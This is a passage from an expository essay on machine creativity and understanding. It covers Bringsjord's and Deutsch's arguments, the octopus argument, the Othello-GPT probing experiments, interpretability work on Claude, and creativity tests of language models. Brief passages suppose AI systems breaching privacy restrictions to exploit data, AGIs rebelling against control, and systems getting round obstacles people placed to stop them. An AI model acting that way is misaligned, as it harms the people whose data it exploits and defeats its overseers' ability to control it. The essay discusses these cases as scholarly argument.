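4. So the belief rests on faith, which science and engineering should not take seriously.

They supported the third premise by pointing to toddlers, who in 2011 used language far better than any machine. They supported the second by arguing that Chalmers's premise that there will be human-level AI isn't certain. They said three things could all be true: human minds can compute things no ordinary computer can, AI runs on ordinary computers, and building an AI is itself an ordinary computation. In that case, AI would never reach the human level.

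But a forecast doesn't have to be certain. The paper uses the philosopher Roderick Chisholm's scale of belief, on which a proposition can be certain, evident, beyond reasonable doubt or merely probable. One of its examples of a distant event is a vast part of California falling into the Pacific after an earthquake. Geologists estimate the chance of a major earthquake from past records and measurements of faults. They have no proof that one will happen and haven't perceived it, but their estimate isn't an act of faith. The paper concludes only that people who believe in the Singularity have no rational basis for doing so, not that it won't happen. People can take precautions against a danger without believing that it will happen, as they do when they insure a house against fire.

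The companion paper, *Belief in the Singularity is Logically Brittle* (2012), makes a stronger claim based on the theory of computation. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that follows a finite list of rules. No Turing machine can solve certain problems, such as determining whether any given program will ever stop. If a program H could always determine this, a programmer could write a program D that runs H on D itself and then does the opposite of what H outputs, running forever if the output is "stops" and stopping if the output is "doesn't stop". H would be wrong about D, so H can't exist. Mathematicians have defined more powerful machines, such as ones that complete infinitely many steps, but nobody has built one.

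Chalmers summarised the paper in a reply to his commentators and pointed out an assumption behind it. With the assumption included as the third premise, the argument is:

1. AI systems are Turing-level machines.
2. A Turing-level machine cannot create a machine above that level.
3. A superintelligent machine would have to be above that level.
4. So AI will never lead to superintelligence.

The argument for the second premise is that a program and any program it writes and runs together form an ordinary computation. Bringsjord repeated the argument in Mind Matters' *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve* (2022), where he called the Singularity mathematically impossible. He said that machines could build only faster machines and that speed isn't intelligence, since we don't admire Aristotle for working quickly or rank Picasso above Rembrandt for painting faster.

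Chalmers's best reply is to the third premise. If people are Turing-level machines, then mice, apes and Einstein all belong to the same class, despite their enormous differences in intelligence. Nothing in the argument shows that Einstein was near the top of that class, so it may have plenty of room for superintelligence. Chalmers also questioned the second premise. The theorem covers only what a machine can do with its internal resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no Turing machine can match, an AI that can manipulate physical objects might use those processes to build a more powerful machine.

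Creativity matters to a secondary argument in the companion paper, though it appears in none of these premises. The argument is that people are above the Turing level and AI is not, so AI can never equal people. To support the first claim, Bringsjord told Mind Matters that mathematicians reason about infinite sets and will have to invent new axioms for sets too large for the current axioms, while an algorithm has to be finite. He added that nobody has a precise description of what it takes to write a novel.

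The examples of mathematicians and novelists are weak evidence that people can do more than a Turing machine. Mathematicians reason about infinite sets by writing finite strings of symbols, which a computer can also handle. Nobody can describe how novelists work, but that may only be because nobody has found out yet. Chalmers saw little reason to think that people exceed a Turing machine. He added that if some natural process does let them exceed it, engineers might be able to build that process into a machine.

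Even if Bringsjord was right about all of this, machines could still be dangerous. Planning an attack or finding a flaw in software doesn't require deciding, for every possible program, whether it will stop. In a note to the 2012 chapter, he and his co-authors imagined machines connected to all the digital information on the planet that suddenly break through every privacy restriction and exploit the data. They called this scenario coherent and perhaps even likely, but said it would involve no fundamentally new functionality. By their own account, machines could gain great power over people without being superintelligent in the sense they rejected.

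### Deutsch on conjecture and criticism

Deutsch, unlike Bringsjord, thought that computers lacked only the right program. In the 2012 text that the Oxford Martin School posted, he wrote that nobody was yet any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been. He thought a single idea might be enough, though it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever". He reasoned that the few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA must contain the information for whatever ability people have and apes lack.

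Deutsch meant the ability to create explanatory knowledge, which consists of conjectured accounts of why things are as they are. He took his account of how people do this from the philosopher Karl Popper. On this account, people guess at an explanation, criticise the guess and discard it if it fails. Observations help them reject bad guesses, but the guesses don't come from the observations.

He illustrated this in the full essay, *Creative blocks*, with the calendar. He had seen thousands of times that the year began with "19", and had never seen an exception. If knowledge came from extrapolating repeated experience, he should have expected "19" again on 1 January 2000, but he expected "20". He also expected "19" to return 17,000 years later, in the year 19000, although nobody had ever lived through such an interval. He could predict all this because he knew how the calendar counts years.

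A defender of induction can answer that this example refutes only a crude kind of extrapolation. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a much better method, which considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives a program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so simpler programs count for more. If someone sees whole years, such as 1997, 1998 and 1999, a very short program that adds one each time accounts for them and predicts 2000.

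Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, gave an argument that applies to more sophisticated methods as well. He wrote that Bayesian updating can fine-tune existing guesses or choose among them but cannot produce new ones. Bayes' rule is

P(h | e) = P(e | h) P(h) / P(e).

Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis h after evidence e, given how probable h was before, but somebody has to think of h first. Solomonoff's method avoids this problem by including every hypothesis that a program can express, but no computer can carry it out in full. Any practical version can search only a tiny part of the possibilities, and finding good hypotheses in a reasonable time is much the same problem as being creative. Deutsch was right that this problem was unsolved, but his argument doesn't show that a program could not learn to solve it.

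He also argued in *Creative blocks* that nobody can specify this ability in advance as programmers specify other functions. A programmer can say exactly what a temperature converter should output for each input, but anyone who could list the acceptable explanations of dark matter would already have made the discovery. One objection is that people can often recognise an answer they could not have found, just as a computer can check a long proof that nobody knew how to write. Deutsch replied in the 2019 essay that the search for explanations has no fixed objective, because people create and improve their objectives as they go. This reply is more convincing for new theories than for proofs or games, because very different theories can fit the same data, and a program that checks only the fit can't determine which of them is a good explanation.

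Deutsch used chess programs as his example of the opposite approach. He wrote that every improvement since Turing's 1948 design had come from confining the program's attention more narrowly to lines of play likely to win. An AGI could choose to lose, play the most interesting move, or invent another game. In his talk with Deutsch and Siskin's discussion series, he therefore called AI, considered as a computer program, the opposite of AGI. He concluded in 2019 that AGI researchers would have to give up defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it.

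### Why Deutsch thought an AGI would be a person

Deutsch holds that people are universal explainers, who can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain. He argues from the universality of computation, as he had in arguing that AGI is possible. If all thinking is computation, a human brain can think whatever an AGI can, given enough time and memory, and technology can supply more of both. If he is right, no machine could ever be as far beyond our understanding as we are beyond that of insects.

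He also defines a person by the ability to create explanations, so an AGI would be a person whatever its hardware. To deprive a running AGI of its computer would be murder or false imprisonment, and to program it like other software would be brainwashing. In Deutsch's view, AGIs could be very dangerous, but "exactly as humans are". His case that this is not a new kind of danger has these steps:

1. Only a mind that creates explanations is good at overcoming unforeseen difficulties.
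2. Any such mind is a person, able to think the same thoughts as we can.
3. Open societies can live with people, including some criminals.
4. So AGIs pose no new kind of danger.

For the third step, he argued that members of an open society have no inherent tendency to violence, and that AGIs with full rights and the same culture as humans would be no different. Courts could fine an AGI that broke the law and so reduce its access to hardware. It could make copies of itself, but would have to share its possessions with them.

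He rejected Bostrom's scenario of an AI that turns the planet into paper clips because he disputed its first step. The more someone forces a creative mind into a single obsession, he wrote, the worse it becomes at dealing with the unexpected. As evidence, he cited prehistoric societies, which he said suppressed new ideas so thoroughly that almost nothing changed for hundreds of thousands of years.

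But Deutsch also wrote in the same essay that the crude knowledge those societies preserved was good enough for them to outclass every other large animal and become the top predator. They dominated other species while hardly innovating. A machine might likewise overpower people by using existing knowledge, even if it never created an explanation.

The problem with the second step is time. A person with a pencil and enough years could do Deep Blue's calculations by hand, but would lose the game on time. The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast doubted that people could easily expand the speed and memory of their brains. He also asked whether everyone could create the theory of quantum computing, when a literacy survey had placed more than a fifth of Americans at a level where people can't total a bank deposit slip. Deutsch responded to the worry about hardware in a 2019 essay, saying that the same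 technology will speed up human thought. That would help only if the technology reached people about as soon as it reached AGIs, and moving a program to a faster computer is much easier than speeding up a brain.

Even without faster hardware, AGIs could do harm on a new scale. Deutsch wrote in 2012 that one exceptionally creative person can be thousands of times as productive as most people, and can do enormous harm by turning to evil. He also considered a rogue programmer who creates billions of AGIs, though he raised this as a problem about their rights and votes. People with a shared grievance are a familiar danger, but no society has had to deal with billions of exceptional people who share one.

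His reassurance also depends on how people raise AGIs. He expected AGIs that grow up free in an open society to behave well, but he thought enslaved AGIs would be entitled to rebel and that some eventually would. If a company created an AGI by training it with rewards and then controlled everything it did, his own theory would predict serious trouble. He would answer that such training can't produce an AGI. His reassurance about machines trained this way therefore depends on the first step of his argument, the experimentally testable claim that a system without creativity cannot cope with the unforeseen.

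### Boden's three kinds of creativity

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden offered a more gradual scale of creativity in *The Creative Mind* (1990). According to Riedl, she held that creative work should be novel, valuable and surprising. She also distinguished ideas new to the person who has them from ideas nobody has had before.

Combinational creativity means putting familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as in a poetic image or an analogy. Riedl's story about aliens and a talking cat requires at least this kind. Exploratory creativity means finding unnoticed possibilities within an established style of thought, such as a game or a school of painting. AlphaGo's 37th move is an example. Transformational creativity, the kind closest to a conceptual leap, means changing one of the rules that define a style, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before.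 Mathematicians did this in the nineteenth century when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and developed new geometries.

Where a result falls on the scale can depend on how one defines the style. Someone who defined the style by the habits of professional players, rather than by the rules of Go, could call AlphaGo's move transformational. Placing a machine's work on the scale therefore requires saying which rules it changed and who had treated them as fixed.

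### What Bringsjord and Deutsch led one to expect

Bringsjord had conceded as early as 1992 that machines would one day pass the Turing test, though he gave no date. But he also made predictions that a machine could clearly prove wrong. In the Mind Matters interview, published in December 2022, he considered whether a machine given one sentence could immediately write a coherent and fairly gripping story of 500 words. "Absolutely not," he said, unless perhaps it plagiarised something online. He also gave machines "no chance" of solving a small arithmetic problem: if Ryan has three apples and Jonathan has five, how many more do they need to reach the seventh prime number, and why? (The seventh prime is 17, so they need nine.)

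A machine that did both would refute these predictions but not his claim that people can do something no algorithm can, because short stories and sums don't obviously require that ability. He set a harder challenge for anyone who thinks mathematical discovery is algorithmic, asking them to produce an algorithm that makes meaningful contributions to mathematics alongside people. He said machines could virtually copy Mozart but had created no music that was both new and coherent.

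On Deutsch's view, we should expect programs trained to meet testable objectives to keep getting better at meeting them without ever creating a new explanation. He thought progress towards AGI would come from philosophy. He proposed no test for AGI and thought that testing during its development might do harm, but he shared Turing's supposition that we would know an AGI when we saw one. He also saw no reason to think that the longer a program keeps a judge unsure whether it is human, the closer it is to being a person. High scores are therefore not evidence against his view, but it would be strong evidence against it if a trained program produced a good explanation that its trainers didn't have, on a question where nobody had fixed in advance what a good answer would look like.

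His reassurance about danger is easier to test. If only creative minds are good at overcoming unforeseen difficulties, then a system trained on a fixed objective should usually fail when it meets an obstacle its designers didn't anticipate. A system that regularly got around such obstacles, including ones people had put there to stop it, would undermine the reassurance even if it never explained anything new.

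## 2020 to 2023: whether a model trained only on text can understand

When Searle described the Chinese room in 1980, no program came close to the fluency he imagined. In 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights that could write passable articles and pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. It also took questions in ordinary English, which the image labellers that Brooks criticised could not do. Whether such a model understood what it wrote mattered in practice to anyone who wanted to rely on it, because a system that only imitated good answers might fail without warning on a case unlike its training text.

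In Searle's Chinese room story, programmers write the rule book and can put their own knowledge of Chinese into it. Nobody wrote GPT-3's rules, so any understanding it had must have come from its training text.

### The octopus argument

In *Climbing towards NLU*, the linguists Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a model cannot gain any understanding from text alone. Their paper appeared a few weeks after GPT-3 and discussed two older models, BERT and GPT-2, but the argument applies to any system trained only to predict text, however much text it gets.

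Bender and Koller use "form" to mean anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation between forms and something outside language, the intents that people use those forms to convey. The relation is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, and understanding e means recovering i. For example, someone who says "Open the window!" wants something done to an actual window. Training text contains many examples of e but never the accompanying i, so Bender and Koller concluded that a model has too little information to learn the relation.

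They illustrated this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict accurately how B will reply to A. It may also notice that certain words turn up in similar contexts, but it still couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects.

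One day O feels lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A as if it were B. Small talk goes well, since replies about the day's events only have to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented and asks what B thinks. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it repeats something B used to say in reply to similar messages, "Cool idea, great job!" A may accept this, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Later, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs B to tell her how to make a weapon from them. O has no idea what she needs, so the deception would fail here if A survived long enough to notice it.

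Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 A's plea, and it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" They also cited experiments on BERT, which had scored surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments. Its score fell to chance when researchers added negated versions of the questions so that particular words no longer predicted the answers.

Bender and Koller's argument resembles Searle's but makes a stronger prediction. Searle assumed that the room's answers would be perfect, whereas Bender and Koller held that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, because its use of language would eventually diverge from that of people who can connect words to the world. If they were right, a text-only model would lack functional understanding too.

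Their argument for this prediction is weaker than their definition of meaning. They considered the objection that O might keep giving sensible answers if it had enough text. They responded that people constantly have new things to say, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But a child who sees thousands of correct sums could either memorise them or learn to add, and then answer sums that nobody has written down. Likewise, a system that predicts text might do better by forming some model of whatever produced the text. Whether training ever leads to this is an empirical question, which their definition can't settle.

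They also allowed that a model might learn some meaning if its training data included something besides form, such as photographs paired with captions or signs of whether a message achieved its purpose. Human ratings of a model's answers are arguably signs of this sort. For programs, they agreed that tests stating the correct output for an input would give partial access to meaning, and developers now train reasoning models on such tests. The argument therefore applies clearly to GPT-3 as OpenAI first trained it, but much less clearly to the chatbots and agents that followed.

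In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors gave this view its slogan in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. The paper described a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training data according to how likely the words are to combine, without reference to meaning. Much of the paper warned about other problems, including the energy used in training and the prejudices in text from the web. Neither it nor Bender and Koller's paper, which objected to hype, argued that AI is safe. But if language models are only parrots, Brooks was right that such machines lack the grasp of the world they would need to outwit people.

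### Othello-GPT

A good answer doesn't by itself show that a model is more than a parrot, because the training text may have contained something similar. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) therefore looked inside a network, using the board game Othello as a setting small enough to check completely. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour.

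Their network, Othello-GPT, has the same design as the GPT language models but is far smaller. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc (the other four squares are full from the start). A game is a list of these tokens, and the network's only task in training was to predict the next one. It never received the rules, a picture of the board, or even the fact that there is a board. One version trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on games drawn from about 140,000 played in human championships.

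They tested each version on games it had not seen. The network's top choice broke the rules 93.29% of the time before any training, 0.01% after training on the random games, and 5.17% after training on the championship games. To rule out memorised games, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy on data with every game that began with that move removed. On games that began with that move, this copy chose an illegal move 0.02% of the time.

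To find out how the network did this, they used probes. A probe is a small, separate program that learns to predict some fact from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. Here the probe predicted whether each square was empty, black or white. The list of moves doesn't give this directly, because a disc may change colour many times after a player places it. If a probe succeeds on new games, the activations contain the information in some form. The best probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified about 26% when used on an untrained network, so the probe was not simply computing the board on its own.

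The probe shows that the network contains information about the board, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, the researchers altered the network's representation of the board. In the middle of a game, they changed the activations so that the probe would report one disc as the opposite colour. They did this in several successive layers, because later layers would otherwise bring back information about the original board. Then they let the network finish its prediction. If the altered board allowed nine legal moves, for example, they took the network's nine most probable moves and counted the illegal moves included and the legal ones left out.

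Over 1,000 such cases, the network's predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, judged by which moves were legal on the altered board, compared with 2.68 without the alteration. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could have reached the altered board, and the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06. These positions could not have appeared in the training games, so the network had no stored response to them and was using its representation of the board to work out which moves were legal.

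Li and colleagues could recover the board only with a probe that had an extra layer of its own. A linear probe, which just takes weighted sums of the activations, was wrong about at least a fifth of the squares. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the linear probe had failed because the network represents discs as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, not as black or white. These labels swap after every move. When the researchers used a linear probe to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", accuracy rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%.

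This made the alteration much simpler. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, they added one fixed vector to the activations:

x′ = x + αd,

where x holds the activations at a given layer, d is the direction the probe had found for "mine" on that square, and α sets the strength. The predictions then contained 0.10 errors on average, about as few as with the more elaborate method. They could also remove a disc from the board by pushing towards "empty", which left 0.02 errors. A linear probe can do very little computation, so its success is better evidence that the network itself had worked out the board.

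Researchers have since reported the same result in other networks, including larger ones. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the task, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral. They reported that all seven learned the layout of the board, with up to 99% accuracy on a test that used no labelled examples, and that the models learned similar features of the board.

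Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the claim that prediction can teach only surface statistics. It also bears on an example from Bender and Koller, who imagined a model trained on every Java program on GitHub without ever seeing one run. They said that a system that had learned what Java means would know how to execute it. A list of Othello moves is rather like a program whose output is a board position, and Othello-GPT learned to compute that output after seeing only lists of moves.

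They could answer that nothing connects the network's tokens to actual discs, and that it has learned a structure but not what the structure is about. That is true, and it may be decisive on their definition of meaning. But they argued that meaning matters in practice because a system without it would eventually make mistakes that revealed the lack, and in this small domain the network handles even boards that could not occur in a real game.

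### Closed worlds and false maps

A board game like this one has fixed rules and no hidden information. Every move in the 20 million training games was legal, so every move carried information about the position. People who write ordinary text, by contrast, leave out what their readers already know, make mistakes and sometimes lie. The network trained on championship games had far less data, and its board could be recovered less accurately, with the best probe misclassifying 9.4% of squares. Li and colleagues left open whether their findings would apply to models of natural language.

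Even in Othello, the network seems to combine a model of the board with shortcuts. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which the network's representation of the whole board first became correct with the layer at which its predictions of legal moves did. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes correct first, and more often so towards the end. They suggested that once few empty squares remain, simpler methods can find legal moves without the full position. Altering the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions in late positions, so it seems to use the board model there too.

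Shortcuts can leave a model with a false picture of its domain. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks almost always proposed a legal next turn, but when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by these directions, it included streets that could not exist. Detours made the networks fail far more often than they would have with a correct map. A later study of planetary orbits similarly found that a model could make good predictions without learning the laws behind them.

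Functional understanding is supposed to carry over to new cases, so a map that fails when a route needs a detour is a poor example of it. But these failures don't show that text-trained models can only parrot. Networks of the same general design formed a usable model of the Othello board and a faulty map of New York, so researchers have to assess understanding separately for each subject and each model.

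### Reading a frontier model

The experiments on games used small networks or specially trained models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues applied related methods to Claude, the commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They looked for the concepts that the model could put into words, whether or not it did.

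At every layer and for every position in the text, a language model holds a long list of activations, h. The researchers measured how a small change to h at layer ℓ and position t affects the final layer, from which the model's output comes, at that position and all later ones. Then they averaged over a thousand samples of text:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], for t′ ≥ t.

The average gives a direction in the activations for each word or part of a word in the model's vocabulary. Pushing the activations in that direction makes the model more likely, across many contexts, to output that word at some point. The researchers could therefore turn the activations at any layer into a ranked list of words. They could also replace one word's direction with another's and see what changed.

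The researchers gave Claude the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appeared in the list at the middle layers. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. In a rhyming couplet, the word "fight" was in the list before the model had begun the second line. When the researchers replaced it with "light", the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light", so a word the model had not yet written was already affecting the words before it.

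Across 50 questions with an unstated step of this kind, swapping the intermediate concept for another chosen at random produced the answer matching the new concept in 54% of cases on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The researchers also swapped the answers directly, to test whether the direction for "ant" simply contains a trace of "6". Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swaps of the answer, as expected if the model works out the animal before the number of legs.

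The researchers also tested the same change with different questions. If the model uses one representation of a country for all of them, replacing "France" with "China" should change the capital, the language and the continent together, and in the example they show, it did. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the right new answer 76 times. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, perhaps because the model handles small numbers differently.

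Critics of probing often point out that a probe may find information the model never uses, and one experiment supports this concern. Researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and changed "Spanish" to "French" in its activations. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. "Spanish" was equally easy to read from the activations in both tasks, but it affected only the choice of author. Evidence from probes alone is therefore weak, and changing a representation and observing the predicted effect provides stronger evidence.

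These word-linked representations account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations at any layer. Anthropic reports that when its researchers blocked them, Claude still conversed normally but lost its higher-order abilities. So fluent language and multi-step reasoning depend on partly different mechanisms, and a reader can't infer from a model's fluency that it can reason in multiple steps, an inference Bender and Koller had warned against.

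The method can name only concepts that have a single token, does not show how concepts combine, and produces some lists that make no sense to a human reader. The findings also come mostly from a company studying its own product, although Neel Nanda, who now works at Google DeepMind, replicated some of them on a model with public weights. Claude's training also included much more than text prediction, so it is not a clean test of the octopus argument, but Gurnee and colleagues did find the same kind of structure in a version of the model that had undergone only the initial stage of next-token prediction.

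Othello-GPT has functional understanding of a board game, at least for inference and prediction. Claude's representation of a spider supports at least some inferences about spiders, through an intermediate step that was not in the prompt. These results refute the general claim that language models contain only associations between words. They don't establish how far the models' understanding extends, and the failed swaps are a reason not to assume that it extends everywhere.

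### Why the same evidence cannot settle conscious understanding

Philosophers distinguish access consciousness from phenomenal consciousness. Information is access-conscious if a system can report it, reason with it and use it to control what it does. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with pain. Gurnee and colleagues claim to have found something like access consciousness in Claude. They take no position on phenomenal consciousness, which Searle's conscious understanding requires.

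Searle could have replied to the spider experiment that the man in the room could do all of Claude's arithmetic by hand, given enough time. At some point he would write down the numbers that correspond to "spider", and if someone swapped them for those of "ant", he would hand out a 6 instead of an 8. He would not know that either calculation had anything to do with animals. The experiment reveals more structure in the program than Searle's opponents could point to in 1980, but his argument was meant to hold whatever structure the program had.

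*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic invited from outside experts, draws different conclusions from the same results. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped to develop the theory that people are conscious of whatever enters a "global workspace", from which many parts of the brain can draw. They believe that being conscious of something consists only of this, so a machine could be conscious too. They think Claude has many of the ingredients of consciousness, though it lacks a body and lasting memory of its conversations. They also reject the description of language models as parrots, citing a model trained only on written chess moves, in which researchers found an encoding of the board and an estimate of the opponent's strength.

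In a separate commentary, Patrick Butlin and three other researchers called the paper the most significant evidence of consciousness that this kind of research had yet found in language models, but they remained very uncertain whether the models have experiences. Scientists developed the workspace theory by comparing conscious and unconscious states in people. That comparison can miss a condition that every human brain always meets, such as being made of living cells, so a model could have the workspace without having experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explanation of the paper for general readers, likewise concludes that the paper shows neither that Claude has experiences nor that it lacks them.

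Both commentaries accept most of the experimental findings but disagree about what connects a function to an experience. Further experiments on the function would not settle that disagreement, so Searle's claim that programs lack conscious understanding has not been refuted, although the model can draw the inference from webs to legs whichever side is right.

### Mitchell and Krakauer's two camps

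Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute described the state of the dispute in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2023). A 2022 survey asked language researchers whether they agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, given enough data and computing power. Of the 480 who responded, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed.

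One camp took the range of tasks that the models could do, and their steady improvement with size, as a sign of real understanding, if not yet at the human level. The other held that fluent language is no evidence of understanding in a system with no experience of the world, and that such models had learned the form of language but not its meaning, as Bender and Koller had argued. Mitchell and Krakauer added that high scores on tests designed for people can mislead, because a model may use statistical clues that the test designers never noticed.

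Mitchell and Krakauer did not side fully with either camp. They described human understanding as relying on compact concepts and models of cause and effect, which let people learn from few examples. Language models rely on correlations across more text than anyone could read, and Mitchell and Krakauer suggested that this might be a different kind of understanding rather than a poor copy of ours. They expected the models to do better on problems that call for vast recorded knowledge, and people to do better where knowledge is scarce and causes matter most.

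## 2022 to 2026: tests of originality in writing and research ideas

Mitchell and Krakauer's point about scarce knowledge applies especially to new ideas, which nobody has recorded yet. In December 2022, Robert Marks, a professor of engineering at Baylor University, used Bringsjord's Lovelace Test to argue that GPT-3 was not creative.

### Marks's test of GPT-3

In Mind Matters' *Did the GPT3 Chatbot Pass the Lovelace Creativity Test?*, Marks asked GPT-3 to multiply 1,111 by 2, and it answered 22. He asked it to solve 3x + 234 = 567, where x is 111, and it answered 123, then 135 on a second try. It also failed at questions that refer to themselves. "Does this question contain ten words?" has six words, but GPT-3 counted eleven one time and ten another. Its training text included many tutorials on multiplication and algebra. Marks concluded that it had memorised how words are arranged without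 learning what the tutorials taught, and so failed the Lovelace Test.

This evidence is weaker now that developers train reasoning models on sums with known answers, and by 2026 the debate about machines and mathematics had shifted to new theorems. Marks had already written that an AI could learn simple algebra if people trained it to, but that the creativity behind the training would be theirs. On that view, a right answer would not have shown that the machine was creative, so a wrong one is only weak evidence that it isn't.

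Sums are also a strange way to apply the test, which a machine passes only if its designers cannot explain its output. A pocket calculator gets 2,222 every time, and its designers can explain every digit. GPT-3's answer of 135 comes closer to passing, since its engineers did not intend it and presumably could not have explained why it gave that exact number.

A better test was Bringsjord's own prediction, published the same month, that no machine could write a coherent and fairly gripping short story on the spot without plagiarism. Within a year people commonly used language models to write stories and poems, and Franceschelli and Musolesi (2023), in *On the Creativity of Large Language Models*, called the results often remarkable. The models plainly write coherent stories on request, though people can still argue about whether those stories are gripping and free of plagiarism.

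### Whether opacity is enough to pass

A language model seems to meet the Lovelace Test's condition trivially, because nobody can fully explain its output. Nobody chose its billions of weights by hand, and even the researchers who traced how Claude got from webs to eight legs could account for only part of the computation. On this reading, everything a model writes passes, even "22", so passing is not evidence of creativity.

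One can also answer that the designers know where the output came from, because they chose the training text and the training method, which makes likely continuations more probable. In Franceschelli and Musolesi's example, a model given the words "I wrote a new poem this morning:" will continue with whatever is most likely to follow, which will be close to what other people have written. On this reading, no language model can pass. But the same explanation fits a poem, a recipe and a wrong sum equally well, so it doesn't explain why the model wrote this poem rather than another. Similarly, saying that John Updike had a human brain and read a great deal doesn't explain why he wrote the novels he did.

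As with earlier programs, the result depends on what counts as an explanation. Marks later discussed the test's limitations on a Mind Matters podcast with the AI researcher Georgios Mappouras, who has proposed a different test and does not rule out machine creativity.

Other tests named after Lovelace drop the condition about explanation. In *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, Gajewska (2025) asked 46 Polish students of cognitive science or computer science to tell human paintings from images made by DALL-E 2, OpenAI's picture generator. Under some conditions they did no better than chance. But she chose error-free images from those OpenAI had posted online, so some of the credit belongs to the people who selected the images.

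### Unusual uses and the Torrance test

Most researchers have instead given models the tests that psychologists use on people. The most common is the Alternate Uses Task, which asks for original uses of an everyday object. Koivisto and Grassini (2023), in *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*, gave it to 256 people and three chatbots, two of them versions of ChatGPT. The objects were a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle, and people had 30 seconds for each. The researchers tested each chatbot on all four objects in each of 11 separate sessions, and limited it to about as many ideas as people gave, each one to three words long.

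Six raters, who did not know that any answers came from a machine, marked each answer from 1 to 5. The chatbots averaged 2.91 and the people 2.47. When the researchers counted only the best answer in each trial, the chatbots averaged 3.61 and the people 3.18. People gave more bad answers, and in 7% of their trials even the best answer scored below 2, which never happened with a chatbot. The chatbots still scored higher when the researchers left out the weakest people. But people gave the highest-rated answers for the rope, the pencil and the candle, and chatbots did so only for the box. For the box, the raters preferred GPT-4's "cat amusement park" to the "cat playhouse" that both a person and the older ChatGPT suggested.

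The 2023 experiment gave people only thirty seconds per object to think of an idea and type it. In *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI*, Carolus, Koch and Feng (2025) repeated it with 100 people. Half worked under the original conditions, while the other half had two minutes per object and instructions that asked for both quality and quantity. The second group still scored lower than the chatbots on average, but the chatbots no longer led on best answers, so part of their advantage in 2023 came from speed.

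In a study that made headlines, *The originality of machines* (2023), Guzik, Byrge and Gilde tested ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, on the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which schools and psychologists have used for decades. They submitted eight sets of its answers to the company that scores the test. According to the University of Montana's *AI Tests Into Top 1% for Original Creative Thinking* (2023), the scorers did not know that AI was involved. They placed ChatGPT in the top 1% for originality and fluency (the number of relevant ideas), and in the 97th percentile for flexibility (the number of different kinds of idea). The comparison group was 2,700 college students across the United States. Some of the 24 Montana students who took the test alongside ChatGPT also reached the top 1%.

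A sceptical reply, Mind Matters' *Does ChatGPT Pass the Creativity Test?*, pointed out that the announcement did not say how many answers ChatGPT had produced in total. If the researchers had picked the best eight, some of the creativity was theirs. The reply also noted that they had used a version of the test from before 1984. The scoring is a more basic problem, because a high score for fluency means little for a machine that can list ideas in seconds. The test also counts an answer as original if few people give it, so a model could give every user the same answer and score as original each time.

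Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing and Understanding Creativity in Large Language Models*, gave six models 700 Torrance-type questions and got a less flattering result. The models did best at elaborating ideas and worst at originality. However, they were weaker than GPT-4, which marked the answers. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) warns that models' performance as judges varies considerably between tasks, so researchers need to check their marks against human ones.

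### Ten unrelated words

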